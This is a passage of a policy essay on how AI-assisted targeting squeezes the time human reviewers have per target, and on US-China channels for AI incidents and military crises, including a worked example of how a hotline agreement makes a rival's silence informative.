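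Suppose software proposes 40 targets an hour and four reviewers each need 15 minutes per target, so together they check 16 an hour. After a ten-hour shift, 240 targets are waiting. The commander can let them wait, find six more reviewers, or tell the existing four to spend only six minutes on each target. Only the last option avoids both delay and extra staff, and the record will still show that a human approved every target.

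The pace of the first day's strikes on Iran suggests that the worry about staff having too little time to check targets is justified. But planners had selected many fixed targets long before the war, so staff had more time to check them than that pace suggests. More time in February might have saved the school in Minab, but so might a working connection between two databases at any point in the previous seven years. An agreement on human control would mean little unless it specified what the human must look at and for how long, and a rival could not easily verify either.

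### The channels between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and the Chinese State Council describing it in nearly identical words. According to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), Bessent said that the wider dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that each side would alert the other directly to serious incidents.

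The channel may not be much use to the navies in the strait. Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of the AI dialogue in September, and officials prepared the next, due on 27 November, through the two countries' trade talks, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Ten days before that meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had spoken of incidents involving each side's models. That might include a misfiring boat, but a duty officer should not have to work that out during an incident.

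A separate memorandum would cover military crises. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the US and Chinese militaries agreed in September to sign it "as soon as possible". Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and agreed that practical measures were important, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). But the memorandum was still under negotiation two weeks later. ABC Color's *Estados Unidos y China negocian un acuerdo para prevenir crisis militares* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post's sources, reports that Beijing had proposed the memorandum and wanted to conclude it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope. It does not appear to have been signed later in Shenzhen.

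The two navies have an older consultative agreement, but experts cited in Kommersant's *SCMP* consider it suitable only for tactical incidents, such as accidental collisions at sea or in the air, and inadequate for a crisis over Taiwan. The sinking in the strait would begin as a tactical incident but could become such a crisis overnight.

### When a rival profits from ambiguity

A hotline helps only if someone answers. Beijing suspended its military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have used it little since. When American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *China defense minister declines US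 meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports that a later defence minister, Dong Jun, declined a meeting in November 2024, days after Biden and Xi issued their statement on nuclear weapons. In each case China refused contact when relations were bad, which is when the United States most needed it.

This silence can be deliberate. Some in Beijing argue that crisis rules protect American patrols near China as a seat belt protects a driver who speeds, and that a little danger keeps the patrols away. A state that thinks this way does not want accidents to be easy to explain. Beijing's interest in the new memorandum may mean that it now sees more benefit in talking, or only that it wants an agreement it can suspend later.

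Agreements can still help against a rival like this, because they make its silence more informative. Suppose A and B have no agreement, and A would stay silent for the first hour after 70% of accidents and 80% of ordered attacks. An hour of silence then raises B's estimate of the chance that A ordered the attack from 7% to only about 8%. Now suppose they have agreed to call within the hour and have practised it every month. A stays silent after only 10% of accidents, because its officers know whom to call and don't have to ask a minister first. If A would still stay silent after 40% of ordered attacks, an hour without a call raises B's estimate from 7% to 23%.

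After an ordered attack, a more cunning rival will call within the hour and report an accident. If A did that every time, silence would be a sign of an accident, and B would learn almost nothing from a prompt call. B would then have to rely on parts of the agreement that are harder to fake, such as an inspection of the boats or a rule that keeps them half a mile away.
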